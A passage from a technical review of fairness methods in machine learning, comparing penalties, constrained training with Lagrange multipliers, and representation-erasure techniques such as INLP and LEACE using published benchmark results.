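A penalty can also fit the developer's aim better. Some developers want a smaller gap but have no reason to accept 0.05 and reject 0.06, as a hard limit of 0.05 would. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. Many fairness projects probably involve preferences, since few developers have an external rule that sets a maximum gap in true positive rates.

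Penalties once did better in experiments on images too. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) reviews work on segmentation, the task of marking the region of an image that an object occupies. When researchers had labels for only some of the pixels, they added limits on the region's size, and a simple quadratic penalty did substantially better than a Lagrangian method. Penalties also performed better in a study that estimated people's poses in three dimensions.

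These results are weak evidence about fairness constraints. The Lagrangian method for segmentation applied its constraints to an auxiliary distribution that the network was then trained to match, and the Lagrangian method for poses used only a random subset of the constraints at each step. Both tasks also had separate constraints for each image, whereas group fairness needs only a few per group.

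The penalties also differed, in that they squared the amount by which the model exceeded a stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical methods that penalise violations this way. This kind of penalty retains the stated limit, but the model usually still exceeds it slightly. In the earlier problem with a gap of 0.20 and a limit of 0.05, a coefficient of 9 would leave a gap of 0.065, and a coefficient of 99 would leave 0.0515.

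Kervadec and colleagues do not recommend these penalties either, because a constraint that already holds adds nothing to the gradient, so training can break it while fixing another and then alternate between them. They propose a logarithmic barrier, a loss term that rises steeply as the model approaches a limit, and extend it so that training can start from a model that breaks the limit. In their segmentation experiments, it outperformed penalties and earlier Lagrangian methods. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports better results with learned multipliers than with fixed coefficients, so the evidence from imaging is now mixed.

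Some constraints can be enforced during training without a coefficient or a multiplier. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer that replaces a batch of predictions with the closest batch that meets the limit, and reports improvements over Lagrangian penalties. However, the limit applies to average scores, which can be equal across groups even when the decisions based on them are not. When predictions arrive in small batches, the method uses a multiplier, and the limit then holds only on average over a long stream.

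### Oklahoma and Virginia

Kliachkin and colleagues' benchmark compares penalties and constraints on fairness tasks. Its Oklahoma task uses census records of 17,917 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with white and non-white people as the groups. The constrained methods limited the difference between the groups' average losses to 0.005. The penalty discouraged a difference in accuracy instead. On test data, the means and standard deviations over ten runs were:

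| Training | Inaccuracy | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.209 ± 0.019 | 0.155 ± 0.015 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.211 ± 0.019 | 0.141 ± 0.028 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 ± 0.013 | 0.108 ± 0.018 |
| Switching | 0.212 ± 0.020 | 0.168 ± 0.036 |

The last column shows how far each group's true and false positive rates are, on average, from the mean of the two groups. This distance is half the difference between the groups, so 0.155 means the rates differed by 0.31 on average.

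SSL-ALM adjusts multipliers and adds terms that stabilize training. It cut the gap by about 30% but made 1.4 more mistakes per hundred people. The penalty's improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the penalty was designed to produce equal accuracy and Kliachkin and colleagues tested only one coefficient on new data.

In their validation results, the loss was sensitive to that coefficient. Raising it from 2 to 3 increased the loss from 0.421 to 0.539, and raising it to 4 increased the loss to 0.676, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. Across twelve settings of SSL-ALM and a version without smoothing, the loss stayed between 0.422 and 0.456, but none of those settings had as small an average violation as the penalty with a coefficient of 3.

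The switching method uses no multipliers. At each step, it reduces the loss if the constraint holds on a sample, and reduces the violation if it doesn't. It met the limit on loss better than any other method, but its error-rate gap was slightly larger than plain training's.

Equal loss did not produce equal error rates, probably because the method's predictions clustered near 0.5. If every predicted probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, every logarithmic loss is between 0.60 and 0.80, so the groups' average losses must be close. Yet one group could still be mostly above the cut-off and the other mostly below it. The surrogate mismatch described earlier can therefore undermine a constraint even when the optimiser enforces it well.

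The Virginia task has five groups, defined by marital status, and requires each group's loss to be within 0.05 of the five-group average. Here the penalty targeted the same deviations as the constraints, which makes the comparison fairer. With a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the largest violation averaged 0.030 on validation data. Raising the coefficient to 0.4 reduced the violation to 0.001, with a loss of 0.512, and raising it to 0.5 eliminated the violation but increased the loss to 0.550. All four settings of SSL-ALM had essentially no violation, with losses from 0.530 to 0.542.

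The tuned penalty therefore performed about as well as constrained training, and Kliachkin and colleagues call the two comparable. On test data, the penalised model eventually broke the limit for divorced people. The main advantage of the multipliers was that every setting worked, although the researchers tried only four settings of each method.

### Damping the multipliers

Multipliers can oscillate, which makes them less convenient. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations. After a long period of violation the total is large, and it takes time to come down once the constraint holds. While it does, training keeps shrinking the gap below the limit, which lowers accuracy. If the multiplier then falls too far, the gap reopens.

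A crude remedy is to reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint holds. But a noisy measurement can trigger the reset by mistake, and keeping a group exactly at its limit usually requires a positive multiplier.

A proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard tool in engineering, also takes account of whether the violation is growing or shrinking:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × violation + κ × (violation − previous violation))

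η is the dual step size and κ sets the amount of damping. Suppose η is 1, κ is 3, and the violation has fallen from 0.15 to 0.10. The ordinary rule would raise the multiplier by 0.10, but the PI rule lowers it by 0.05 because the gap is closing quickly. If the violation had grown from 0.10 to 0.15, the PI rule would raise the multiplier by 0.30, twice as much as the ordinary rule.

The augmented Lagrangian, a much older remedy, adds a quadratic penalty on violations to the ordinary Lagrangian. The penalty can make the objective curve upwards around the right answer. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, adding (c/2)(sin x − 0.5)² does this once c exceeds about 1.54. The value of c doesn't have to be exactly right, as it would with a penalty alone, because the multiplier removes the remaining violation.

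*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian and updating the multiplier with a PI controller are closely related. The gradient of the quadratic term is the constraint's gradient multiplied by c × violation, so the model is updated as if the multiplier were λ + c × violation. Because λ is a running total of past violations, this adds a multiple of the current violation to that total, as a PI controller does. The two methods take the model through the same steps for equality constraints and converge to the same set of solutions for inequality constraints.

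The equivalence assumes that the model takes one gradient step per multiplier update. If it takes many steps, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly. In the earlier example, where the model fully re-optimises after every update, the multiplier alternated between 0 and 0.6 with a step size of 4, and a PI correction with κ = 1 would widen this to between 0 and 1.2. Too much damping also slows training, because the objective becomes much steeper in some directions than in others.

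Sohrabi and colleagues tested PI control with a neural network on Adult, the census dataset, requiring equal rates of positive predictions across ten groups defined by race and sex. Without constraints, the largest violation was 20%. Both ordinary updates and PI control reduced it to about 1.7%, but training accuracy was 89% with ordinary updates and 92.4% with PI control. Part of that difference may be memorisation, since Cotter and colleagues' unconstrained linear model reached only about 86% on Adult's test data.

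PI control worked well here only after Sohrabi and colleagues smoothed the measured violations with a moving average. Without smoothing, the controller reacted to noise and the multipliers became unstable, even with the constraints measured on the whole training set once per epoch. For tuning, they suggest starting with a large κ and then trying several values of η around one that works for ordinary updates.

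Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, applied the augmented Lagrangian to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Their constraint limits how much a prediction may change when someone's recorded sex or race changes. This is a different kind of fairness from equal error rates. Compared with the ordinary Lagrangian, the multipliers moved more smoothly and the final model was slightly more accurate. The share of predictions that changed when the recorded sex was flipped fell from 7.6% to 1.5%.

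Drawing at random from the models trained with the ordinary Lagrangian gave similar results, but the augmented Lagrangian ends with one usable model and so avoids the objections to random decisions.

### Choosing among the trained models

Even with well-behaved multipliers, developers usually train several models with different tolerances and have to choose one. To narrow the choice, they usually measure every model on held-out development data and keep only those on the Pareto frontier.

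Training an unconstrained model first is useful because it shows which tolerances can make a difference. In the A and B example, the largest deviation is 0.18, so with equal group weights any tolerance above that changes nothing. Maheshwari and Perrot found this pattern on CelebA's photographs. As they loosened the tolerance, accuracy rose until it matched the unconstrained model's.

Subramanian and colleagues set a limit on the loss in predictive performance, 5% or 10%, and choose the model on the frontier with the lowest average violation within that limit. Maheshwari and Perrot use a similar rule. They keep the models from the last five epochs of every run, find the highest validation accuracy among them, and choose the fairest model within three percentage points of it. Using this rule for every method, they found that none was consistently best across datasets and fairness measures.

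The earlier example had two frontier models, one with 90% accuracy and a maximum violation of 0.18, the other with 88% and 0.05. Suppose there is also a third, with 86% and 0.03. A budget of one percentage point selects the 90% model, a budget of three selects the 88% model, and a budget of five selects the 86% model. The budget determines how fair the chosen model is, and ν only helps to generate candidates, much as a penalty coefficient would. Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability no longer applies, because nobody has committed to a specific limit on the gap.

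A developer who must meet a limit should reverse the rule, keeping only the models that meet it on development data and choosing the most accurate of them. With a limit of 0.10, that is the 88% model. If no model qualifies, the developer learns that the requirement is still unmet, which an accuracy budget would not show. Under either rule, the chosen model's violation on development data is likely to be lower than its true violation, because choosing among many noisy measurements favours models whose measured violations are low by chance.

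## Removing group information from a trained model's representations

Fixed penalties and constraints both require developers to retrain the classifier, which they sometimes cannot do because a supplier owns the model or retraining costs too much. Representation debiasing edits the output of the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a representation, without changing the encoder itself. Subramanian and colleagues accept that this may be the only option when retraining is impossible.

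Supporters see other advantages too. The edit is usually a single matrix multiplication. *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (2026) notes that developers can redirect such methods to a different attribute, and that some edits can be computed directly from a formula. One edited representation can also serve many users. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that share representations of X-rays, instead of the images, for others to train small classifiers on. Developers need the protected attributes of the people in the training data to fit the edit, but unlike with group thresholds, they don't need a new person's attributes to apply it.

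*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) starts from the principle that decisions about jobs and loans should not depend on race, gender or age. If such an attribute cannot be recovered from the input to a network's last layer, that layer cannot use it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, works like this for a binary attribute such as sex:

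1. Train the network for its ordinary task, freeze the encoder, and compute the representation x of every training example.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict sex from x. Its weights, scaled to length one, form a vector w, and its score is w·x (leaving out any constant).
3. Replace every x with x − (w·x)w, which deletes the part of x that lies along w.
4. Train a new sex classifier on the edited representations and delete its direction as well. Continue until no linear classifier beats always guessing the more common sex.
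5. Retrain the network's last layer, which is linear, on the edited representations.

The nullspace of w is the set of points whose score w·x is zero, and step 3 moves every point into it. For example, if w = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8), the point (2, 1) has a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The projection therefore subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The point (−1, −2) has a score of −2.2 and moves to (0.32, −0.24), which also scores zero, so the direction w can no longer separate the two points.

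The two points are still distinct. Both now lie on the line through the origin and (0.8, −0.6), at distances of 1 and 0.4 from the origin, so another classifier might tell them apart. The method repeats for this reason, but in two dimensions a second projection would move every point to the origin, leaving no information for classification.

Real representations have more dimensions. The language model BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 successive classifiers to delete directions from that representation. For a binary attribute, each classifier removes one dimension.

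The number of iterations controls the strength of the removal. More iterations usually shrink the gap between groups but also lower accuracy. As with a penalty coefficient, a developer can't predict the remaining gap from this number, but trying another value takes little compute because the encoder never changes.

Ravfogel and colleagues also noticed that a classifier can fail to predict sex from a representation across a whole dataset and still predict it among, say, nurses. This matters for equal opportunity, which compares people who share the same true class. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each sex classifier only on examples from a single, randomly chosen class.

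On the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, INLP reduced BERT's root mean square (RMS) gap between men's and women's TPRs from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The RMS gap is the square root of the average, over professions, of the squared difference between men's and women's TPRs.

Removing group information lowers accuracy more when the attribute is strongly correlated with the label. In another experiment, a classifier labeled tweets written in African American English or Standard American English as happy or sad. When the two dialects were equally common in both classes, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones were in the other, INLP reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

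### Several attributes at once

Subramanian and colleagues extended INLP to several attributes by training a classifier for each group and keeping only what lies in every classifier's nullspace, so that an edited representation scores zero on all of them. In their tweet data, the 80 gerrymandering groups require 80 classifiers. Each classifier removes one direction, so one iteration removes up to 80 dimensions and four remove up to 320. The actual number should be slightly lower, because the classifiers for women and for men differ only in sign and therefore remove the same direction. After four iterations, predictive performance fell sharply.

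One way to remove information about several group attributes without erasing the whole representation is to delete only the principal component of the classifiers' stacked weight vectors, the single direction that best summarises them. Suppose the representation has two dimensions, the sex classifier has weights (1, 0) and the race classifier has weights (0.8, 0.6). Only the origin scores zero on both, so projecting onto the intersection of their nullspaces would erase everything. The principal component is about (0.95, 0.32), which accounts for 90% of the squared weights. Deleting it removes most of what both classifiers use and leaves one dimension.

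Later iterations can remove the remaining group information, and a developer can stop after any of them. On development data, stopping early gave a much better trade-off between predictive performance and fairness than deleting all 80 directions.

### Erasing an attribute in one step

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that hiding gender from linear classifiers does not require repeated projections. A single projection along the difference between the group means works about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the rest of the representation less.

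*LEACE* (2023) explains why. It proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average representation. The best edit is then the smallest one that makes the averages equal, and a formula gives it:

edited x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the data need no rescaling and average zero, the formula reduces to the projection in the worked example, with w pointing from one group's average to the other's.

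LEACE deletes one dimension for a binary attribute. It deleted 17 dimensions to remove linear information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's representations, whereas 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left some of that information.

LEACE does not take the task into account, so it can delete information needed for the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, also required the edit to leave the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. When the attribute and the label were strongly related, their method, SPLICE (later called SPLINCE), was more accurate than LEACE, both overall and for the combination of attribute and label with the lowest accuracy.

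But they also prove that this advantage disappears if the developer retrains the last layer without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. All erasers that delete the same directions then lead to identical predictions. The loss in task performance depends on which directions the eraser deletes, and treating the remaining directions carefully cannot recover it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

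The attribute may be recoverable despite this guarantee. Suppose one group's representations are the single numbers −2 and 2, equally often, and the other's are −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing about membership. A rule based on distance from zero still identifies everyone's group. Even a simple cut-off at 1.5 classifies three quarters of people correctly if the groups are the same size. The theorem allows this because it limits average loss under the usual smooth training losses, not the number of correct guesses.

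In practice, a neural network can still recover group information after a removal method has been applied. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. After He and colleagues applied LEACE to encoders' representations of CelebA photographs, a neural network recovered the group with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

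Deleting these directions also removes the label information they carry, at least for linear classifiers. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC on the task from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the label information remained in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

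### From clean representations to error rates

Equal averages do not imply equal error rates either. LEACE makes the covariance between the attribute and every linear score zero, as Zafar and colleagues' constraint does for one classifier when its limit is zero, so it has the same weakness. In the example where one group's scores are −2 and 2 and the other's are −1 and 1, a cut-off of 1.5 accepts half of the first group and nobody in the second.

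A more fundamental problem arises when the groups have different shares of actual positives. In the A and B example, half of A and a fifth of B are actual positives. Suppose a linear score is d points higher, on average, for positives than for negatives in both groups. If the two groups' negatives had equal averages, A's overall average would be 0.3d above B's because A has more positives. Erasure forces the overall averages to be equal, so A's positives must score 0.3d below B's positives on average, and likewise for negatives. With similarly shaped scores and one cut-off, A then has the lower TPR. B had the lower TPR before erasure, so the shift may narrow the gap at first, but it isn't guaranteed to stop when the TPRs are equal.

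He and colleagues prove in general that when the attribute and the label are associated, no linear score on a fully erased representation can both be informative about the label and have the same average for each group within each true class. The effect appears in the X-ray example. After LEACE, collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones.

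The most direct test of the link is by Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They trained classifiers on tweets and biographies using several methods. Adversarial training trains the encoder to defeat networks that try to predict the attribute. Their own contrastive method pulls examples with the same label together while mixing the groups. A method called Gate does the opposite of erasure and feeds the protected attribute into the model, with balanced training. Leakage is the accuracy with which a neural network recovers the attribute from the finished representation:

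| Method | Leakage, tweets | RMS gap, tweets | Leakage, biographies | RMS gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 0.39 | 98.0% | 0.15 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 0.14 | 97.6% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78.8% | 0.10 | 88.6% | 0.09 |
| Gate | 100% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Contrastive | 54.2% | 0.12 | 76.3% | 0.16 |

Gate's gaps were among the smallest, even though its representations fully revealed the attribute. The contrastive method hid the attribute best, but on biographies its gap was slightly larger than with ordinary training. Hiding the attribute therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for equal true positive rates.

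Shen and colleagues also report that the two kinds of fairness had a correlation of 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies. These numbers deserve less weight than the table, because they come from simulated points based on five runs of each method, and Gate was included because it should break the link between the two kinds of fairness. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the associations that language models learn between groups and words such as job titles.

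*LEACE* gives stronger evidence that refitting a classifier can bring back much of the gap, because its experiment holds the representation fixed. When a profession classifier was applied to the edited BERT representations, the RMS gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the same edited representations raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. This weakens the case for sharing one edited representation across many tasks, because each recipient will fit a new classifier. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that, even for demographic parity, no representation can guarantee that every classifier built on it will be fair in every population.

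A smaller gap may also come from levelling down. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) found that INLP reduced the RMS gap across 28 professions from 15.7 to 12.1 percentage points. But the TPR fell from 80.6% to 78.9% for women and from 78.7% to 76.8% for men, and the gap widened in 14% of the professions. They propose that a debiasing method should be credited with a smaller gap only if it does no harm to the worse-served group.

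### The defenders' reply

Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that hiding an attribute, as INLP aims to do, does not in general amount to equal opportunity or equalized odds, but that it correlates with such measures in practice. Shen and colleagues' own table gives some support for that correlation, since INLP reduced the gap on both datasets. High leakage to a neural network is also a weak objection to INLP when the decision layer is linear, because that layer cannot use most of the leaked information.

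Newer methods try to remove non-linear traces as well. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and projects along their gradients, which avoids using up dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports what happens as erasure gets stronger. These are its results for tweets in the most skewed setting:

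| Accuracy at recovering race | Sentiment accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 72.4% | 0.38 |
| 75% | 70.4% | 0.24 |
| 65% | 64.1% | 0.09 |
| 55% | 57.8% | 0.09 |

Erasure narrowed the gap, which supports the defenders. But the last step lowered accuracy by six percentage points without changing the gap. In the balanced setting, the whole process cut the gap only from 0.14 to 0.09.

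The trade-off has since improved. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a gap of about 0.04 at roughly 70% sentiment accuracy without using sentiment labels. Obliviator, also without those labels, barely reaches 60% accuracy at that gap. *MUtE* (2026) also finds substantial fairness gains on the biographies. Non-linear erasure can therefore produce small gaps, but a developer still has to measure them.

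A version of LEACE by He and colleagues equalises the group averages separately within each true class, which is closer to what equalized odds requires. On the X-rays, the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.865 with this version and 0.731 with standard LEACE, and an attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect the tube about as well after either one. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly related, the benefit was too small to be statistically significant.

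This looks like the best repair when attributes and labels are strongly associated, but He and colleagues measured rankings, not gaps in TPR, so its effect on equal opportunity is still unknown. It also loses part of the original appeal, because fitting it requires task labels as well as protected attributes, and the result suits only that task. A hospital that wanted to share X-rays for ten diagnoses might need ten edited versions.

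## Constrained training and representation debiasing compared on the same data

Results for INLP and constrained training are hard to compare when they come from different data and models. Subramanian and colleagues made the first direct comparison on text, using two datasets in which each person has several protected attributes.

### Tweets, nurses and surgeons

The first dataset contains English tweets labelled for hate speech, with 23,000 for training, 5,000 for development and 5,000 for testing. Subramanian and colleagues kept only tweets with complete labels for the author's gender, age (above the median or not), location (in the United States or not) and race (white or not). Their base model was a biGRU, a recurrent neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions.

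The second dataset contains only the nurses and surgeons from De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, two heavily stereotyped professions, with 13,000 biographies for training, 1,700 for development and 5,400 for testing. The protected attributes are gender and economic status. Men make up 90% of the surgeons, and women make up 87% of the nurses. To label economic status, a program matched places and institutions in each biography's first sentence to a country, and World Bank data determined whether that country counted as wealthy. A manual check of more than 200 biographies found 93% of these labels correct. The classifier was a small neural network on top of BERT's representation of the text.

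Each method had three versions, which used single attributes, full intersections, or all combinations (the gerrymandering groups). These versions covered 8, 16 and 80 groups respectively for the tweets, and 4, 4 and 8 for the biographies. INLP deletes directions that identify the covered groups, while constrained training limits how far their TPRs deviate. The researchers measured every model's violations over all 80 groups of tweet authors or all 8 groups in the biographies. A tweet model constrained only on single attributes was therefore also evaluated on 72 groups that had no constraint of their own.

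For INLP, they varied the number of iterations from one to the number of dimensions in the representation. For constrained training, they varied the tolerance, the number of iterations and the group weight. They then picked the model with the lowest average violation on development data among those that lost no more than 5% or 10% of the F-score. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the TPR and precision (the share of positive labels that are correct), so it is high only when both are high.

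With the 5% budget, the chosen models had these results on test data:

| Method | Groups used | Tweets: F-score | Max. violation | Avg. violation | Biographies: F-score | Max. violation | Avg. violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| INLP | Single attributes | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| INLP | Intersections | 0.785 | 0.312 | 0.083 | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
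| INLP | All combinations | 0.778 | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.917 | 0.242 | 0.090 |
| Constraints | Single attributes | 0.777 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.953 | 0.134 | 0.041 |
| Constraints | Intersections | 0.772 | 0.254 | 0.063 | 0.949 | 0.225 | 0.065 |
| Constraints | All combinations | 0.759 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.951 | 0.170 | 0.049 |

### Smaller violations at a similar F-score

On the tweet data, INLP on all combinations and constraints on single attributes had almost the same F-score (0.778 and 0.777), but the constrained model's maximum and average violations were a little over half as large as INLP's. INLP's maximum violation of 0.453 was worse than the original model's 0.338.

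Constraints did even better on the biographies. With single attributes, they cut the average violation from 0.100 to 0.041 and lowered the F-score by only 0.002. INLP on intersections did not lower the F-score, but it reduced the average violation only to 0.090.

On both datasets and at both budgets, every constrained model had a lower average violation than every INLP model. The same was true of the maximum violation, except on the tweets at the 10% budget. There, the model with constraints on single attributes had a maximum violation of 0.274, higher than that of any of the three INLP models.

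At the 5% budget the same method had a maximum of 0.230, so raising the budget increased the worst group's deviation even though the average fell from 0.048 to 0.031. This can happen because the selection rule uses only the average, which one group out of 80 barely affects. A developer who cares about the worst-served group should select on the maximum, or at least check it.

On the biographies, when INLP used single attributes or intersections, the rule picked the same models with a 10% budget as with a 5% budget. Further projections therefore either reduced the F-score too much or failed to lower the average violation.

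### Whether finer groups help

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that adding intersections helps INLP but helps constrained training only mildly. The evidence for INLP is mixed. On the tweets at the 10% budget, its average violation fell from 0.076 with single attributes to 0.064 with intersections and 0.054 with all combinations, at nearly the same F-score. At the 5% budget, the order was reversed. On the biographies, using all combinations lowered the maximum violation, but it also lowered the F-score by about three points and slightly raised the average violation.

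In constrained training, defining groups by all attribute combinations instead of single attributes mainly lowered the maximum deviation on tweets, from 0.230 to 0.135 at the 5% budget and from 0.274 to 0.150 at the 10% budget. This makes sense because each constraint limits one group's deviation, so constraining all 80 groups directly limits the largest deviation. The average deviation, which has no constraint of its own, was higher with all combinations. On the biographies, constraining single attributes gave a lower maximum and average.

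On the tweets, constraints on all combinations of attributes gave the lowest maximum violation, but constraints on single attributes gave a lower average. The average was 0.048 with single attributes and 0.059 with all combinations at the 5% budget, and 0.031 and 0.047 at the 10% budget. The paper nevertheless describes constraints on all combinations as the fairest, with the lowest maximum and average violations. Which version is fairest depends on whether one cares more about the typical group or the worst-off one.

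### Reasons for caution

Subramanian and colleagues report one figure for each model without error bars, and some of their groups must be very small. If half of the 5,400 test biographies are of nurses, only about 68 of those nurses would come from outside wealthy countries, since 97.5% of the nurses come from wealthy ones. About nine of the 68 would be men, if gender and economic status were unrelated among nurses. One mistake in a group of nine changes the group's rate by 0.11, so differences of a few hundredths between maximum violations mean little. The consistent advantage of constraints across datasets and budgets is more convincing than any single number.

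The measure also favours constrained training, which limits deviations in TPR, while INLP never takes the TPR into account. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) points out that adversarial training, another way of removing group information, corresponds to demographic parity rather than equal opportunity if it ignores the task label. The same reasoning applies to INLP when its group classifiers ignore the label. The comparison is still fair for a developer who wants equal TPRs, since a method that targets them directly should do better. But it doesn't show which method would do better on false positive rates.

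Nurses and surgeons are a hard case for erasure in particular, because gender and profession are so strongly correlated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) warns that TPR gaps may be a poor measure of fairness when label and attribute are this correlated, because strong debiasing inevitably lowers task performance. The claim that performance inevitably drops seems too strong in general, since the constrained model lost almost none of its F-score on these biographies.

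INLP is also only one projection method, and a fairly old one. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports profession accuracy on the biographies roughly 13 to 18 percentage points higher than competing erasers achieve at about the same level of erasure. A modern eraser might therefore come closer to constrained training, but the two would need to be compared on the same data.

### The rate for the worst-served group

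Violations show how far groups are from the overall rate, but not whether anyone is better off. *Fair Without Leveling Down* reports the lowest TPR of any group, using the same collection of hate-speech tweets with the same four author attributes. The comparison used frozen encoders and included INLP, in the version for several attributes, and FairGrad, the relative of constrained training that adjusts weights on each group's examples. Three more tasks were recognising smiles in CelebA photographs and predicting people's numeracy and anxiety from their written answers. The lowest group TPRs, averaged over five runs, were:

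| Task | Ordinary training | FairGrad | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech tweets | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Smiles | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Numeracy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Anxiety | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

On the tweets, INLP halved the worst-served group's true positive rate (TPR) and lowered the best-served group's from 0.96 to 0.73. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 0.79 to 0.67. FairGrad barely changed the worst-served group's TPR. These results agree with the earlier finding that constraints work better than INLP on these tweets.

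By contrast, INLP had the highest worst-group TPR of the three methods on each of the other three tasks, without losing balanced accuracy. The differences are mostly within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that INLP is better on those tasks, but they are a good reason not to generalise from the tweet results.

The gains from every method shrank as the number of attributes grew. On the smile task, the best method improved the worst-served group's false positive rate by 0.26 with one attribute but by only 0.03 with four. This is probably because each added attribute leaves fewer training examples per group, and neither constraints nor projections add data.

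### Comparisons with more methods

*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested INLP and Subramanian and colleagues' constrained model alongside several other methods. The first task was to classify the tweets in two dialects as happy or sad, and the training data had the 80% imbalance but the test data did not. The second task used the biographies with all 28 professions. The encoders stayed frozen in both tasks, so every method trained only a small classifier on top.

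Shen and colleagues' own method is a fixed penalty on differences in loss between groups that share a true class:

ℓ + c Σ_y Σ_g |ℓ_{y,g} − ℓ_y|

Here ℓ_{y,g} is the average loss for members of group g whose true class is y, and ℓ_y is the average loss for everyone in that class. With two groups, the penalty raises the weight on the higher-loss group in each class by c and lowers the weight on the other group by c.

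The results below are averages over ten runs, with F-scores in per cent and RMS gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Tweets: F-score | Gap | Biographies: F-score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| INLP | 72.8 | 36.8 | 79.5 | 13.5 |
| Constraints | 75.2 | 15.9 | – | – |
| Reweighted examples | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 10.8 |
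| Loss-gap penalty | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |

On the tweets, constrained training again did much better than INLP, with a gap less than half as large and a higher F-score. But reweighting the examples so that each combination of dialect and sentiment counted equally worked about as well as constrained training. The imbalance in the training data caused most of the gap here, which also explains why nearly every method raised the F-score. Fairness methods rarely do that when the training and test data have the same imbalance.

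The fixed penalty produced the smallest gap on the tweets, with almost the same F-score as the constrained model. The constrained model's gap also varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points compared with 1.4 for the penalty. The advantage over INLP therefore comes from targeting error rates during training, and adjustable multipliers are only one way to do so.

The constrained model did not converge on the biographies, so it has no results for them. Shen and colleagues suspect that the method is brittle with many classes. Limiting each gender's deviation from the overall TPR in each of 28 professions requires 112 inequalities, and some professions have few examples. Adaptive methods can work on this task, though. FairBatch, which repeatedly adjusts each group's share of the training batches based on the current gap, cut the gap from 16.7 to 10.8 points and lowered the F-score by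 only 0.4.

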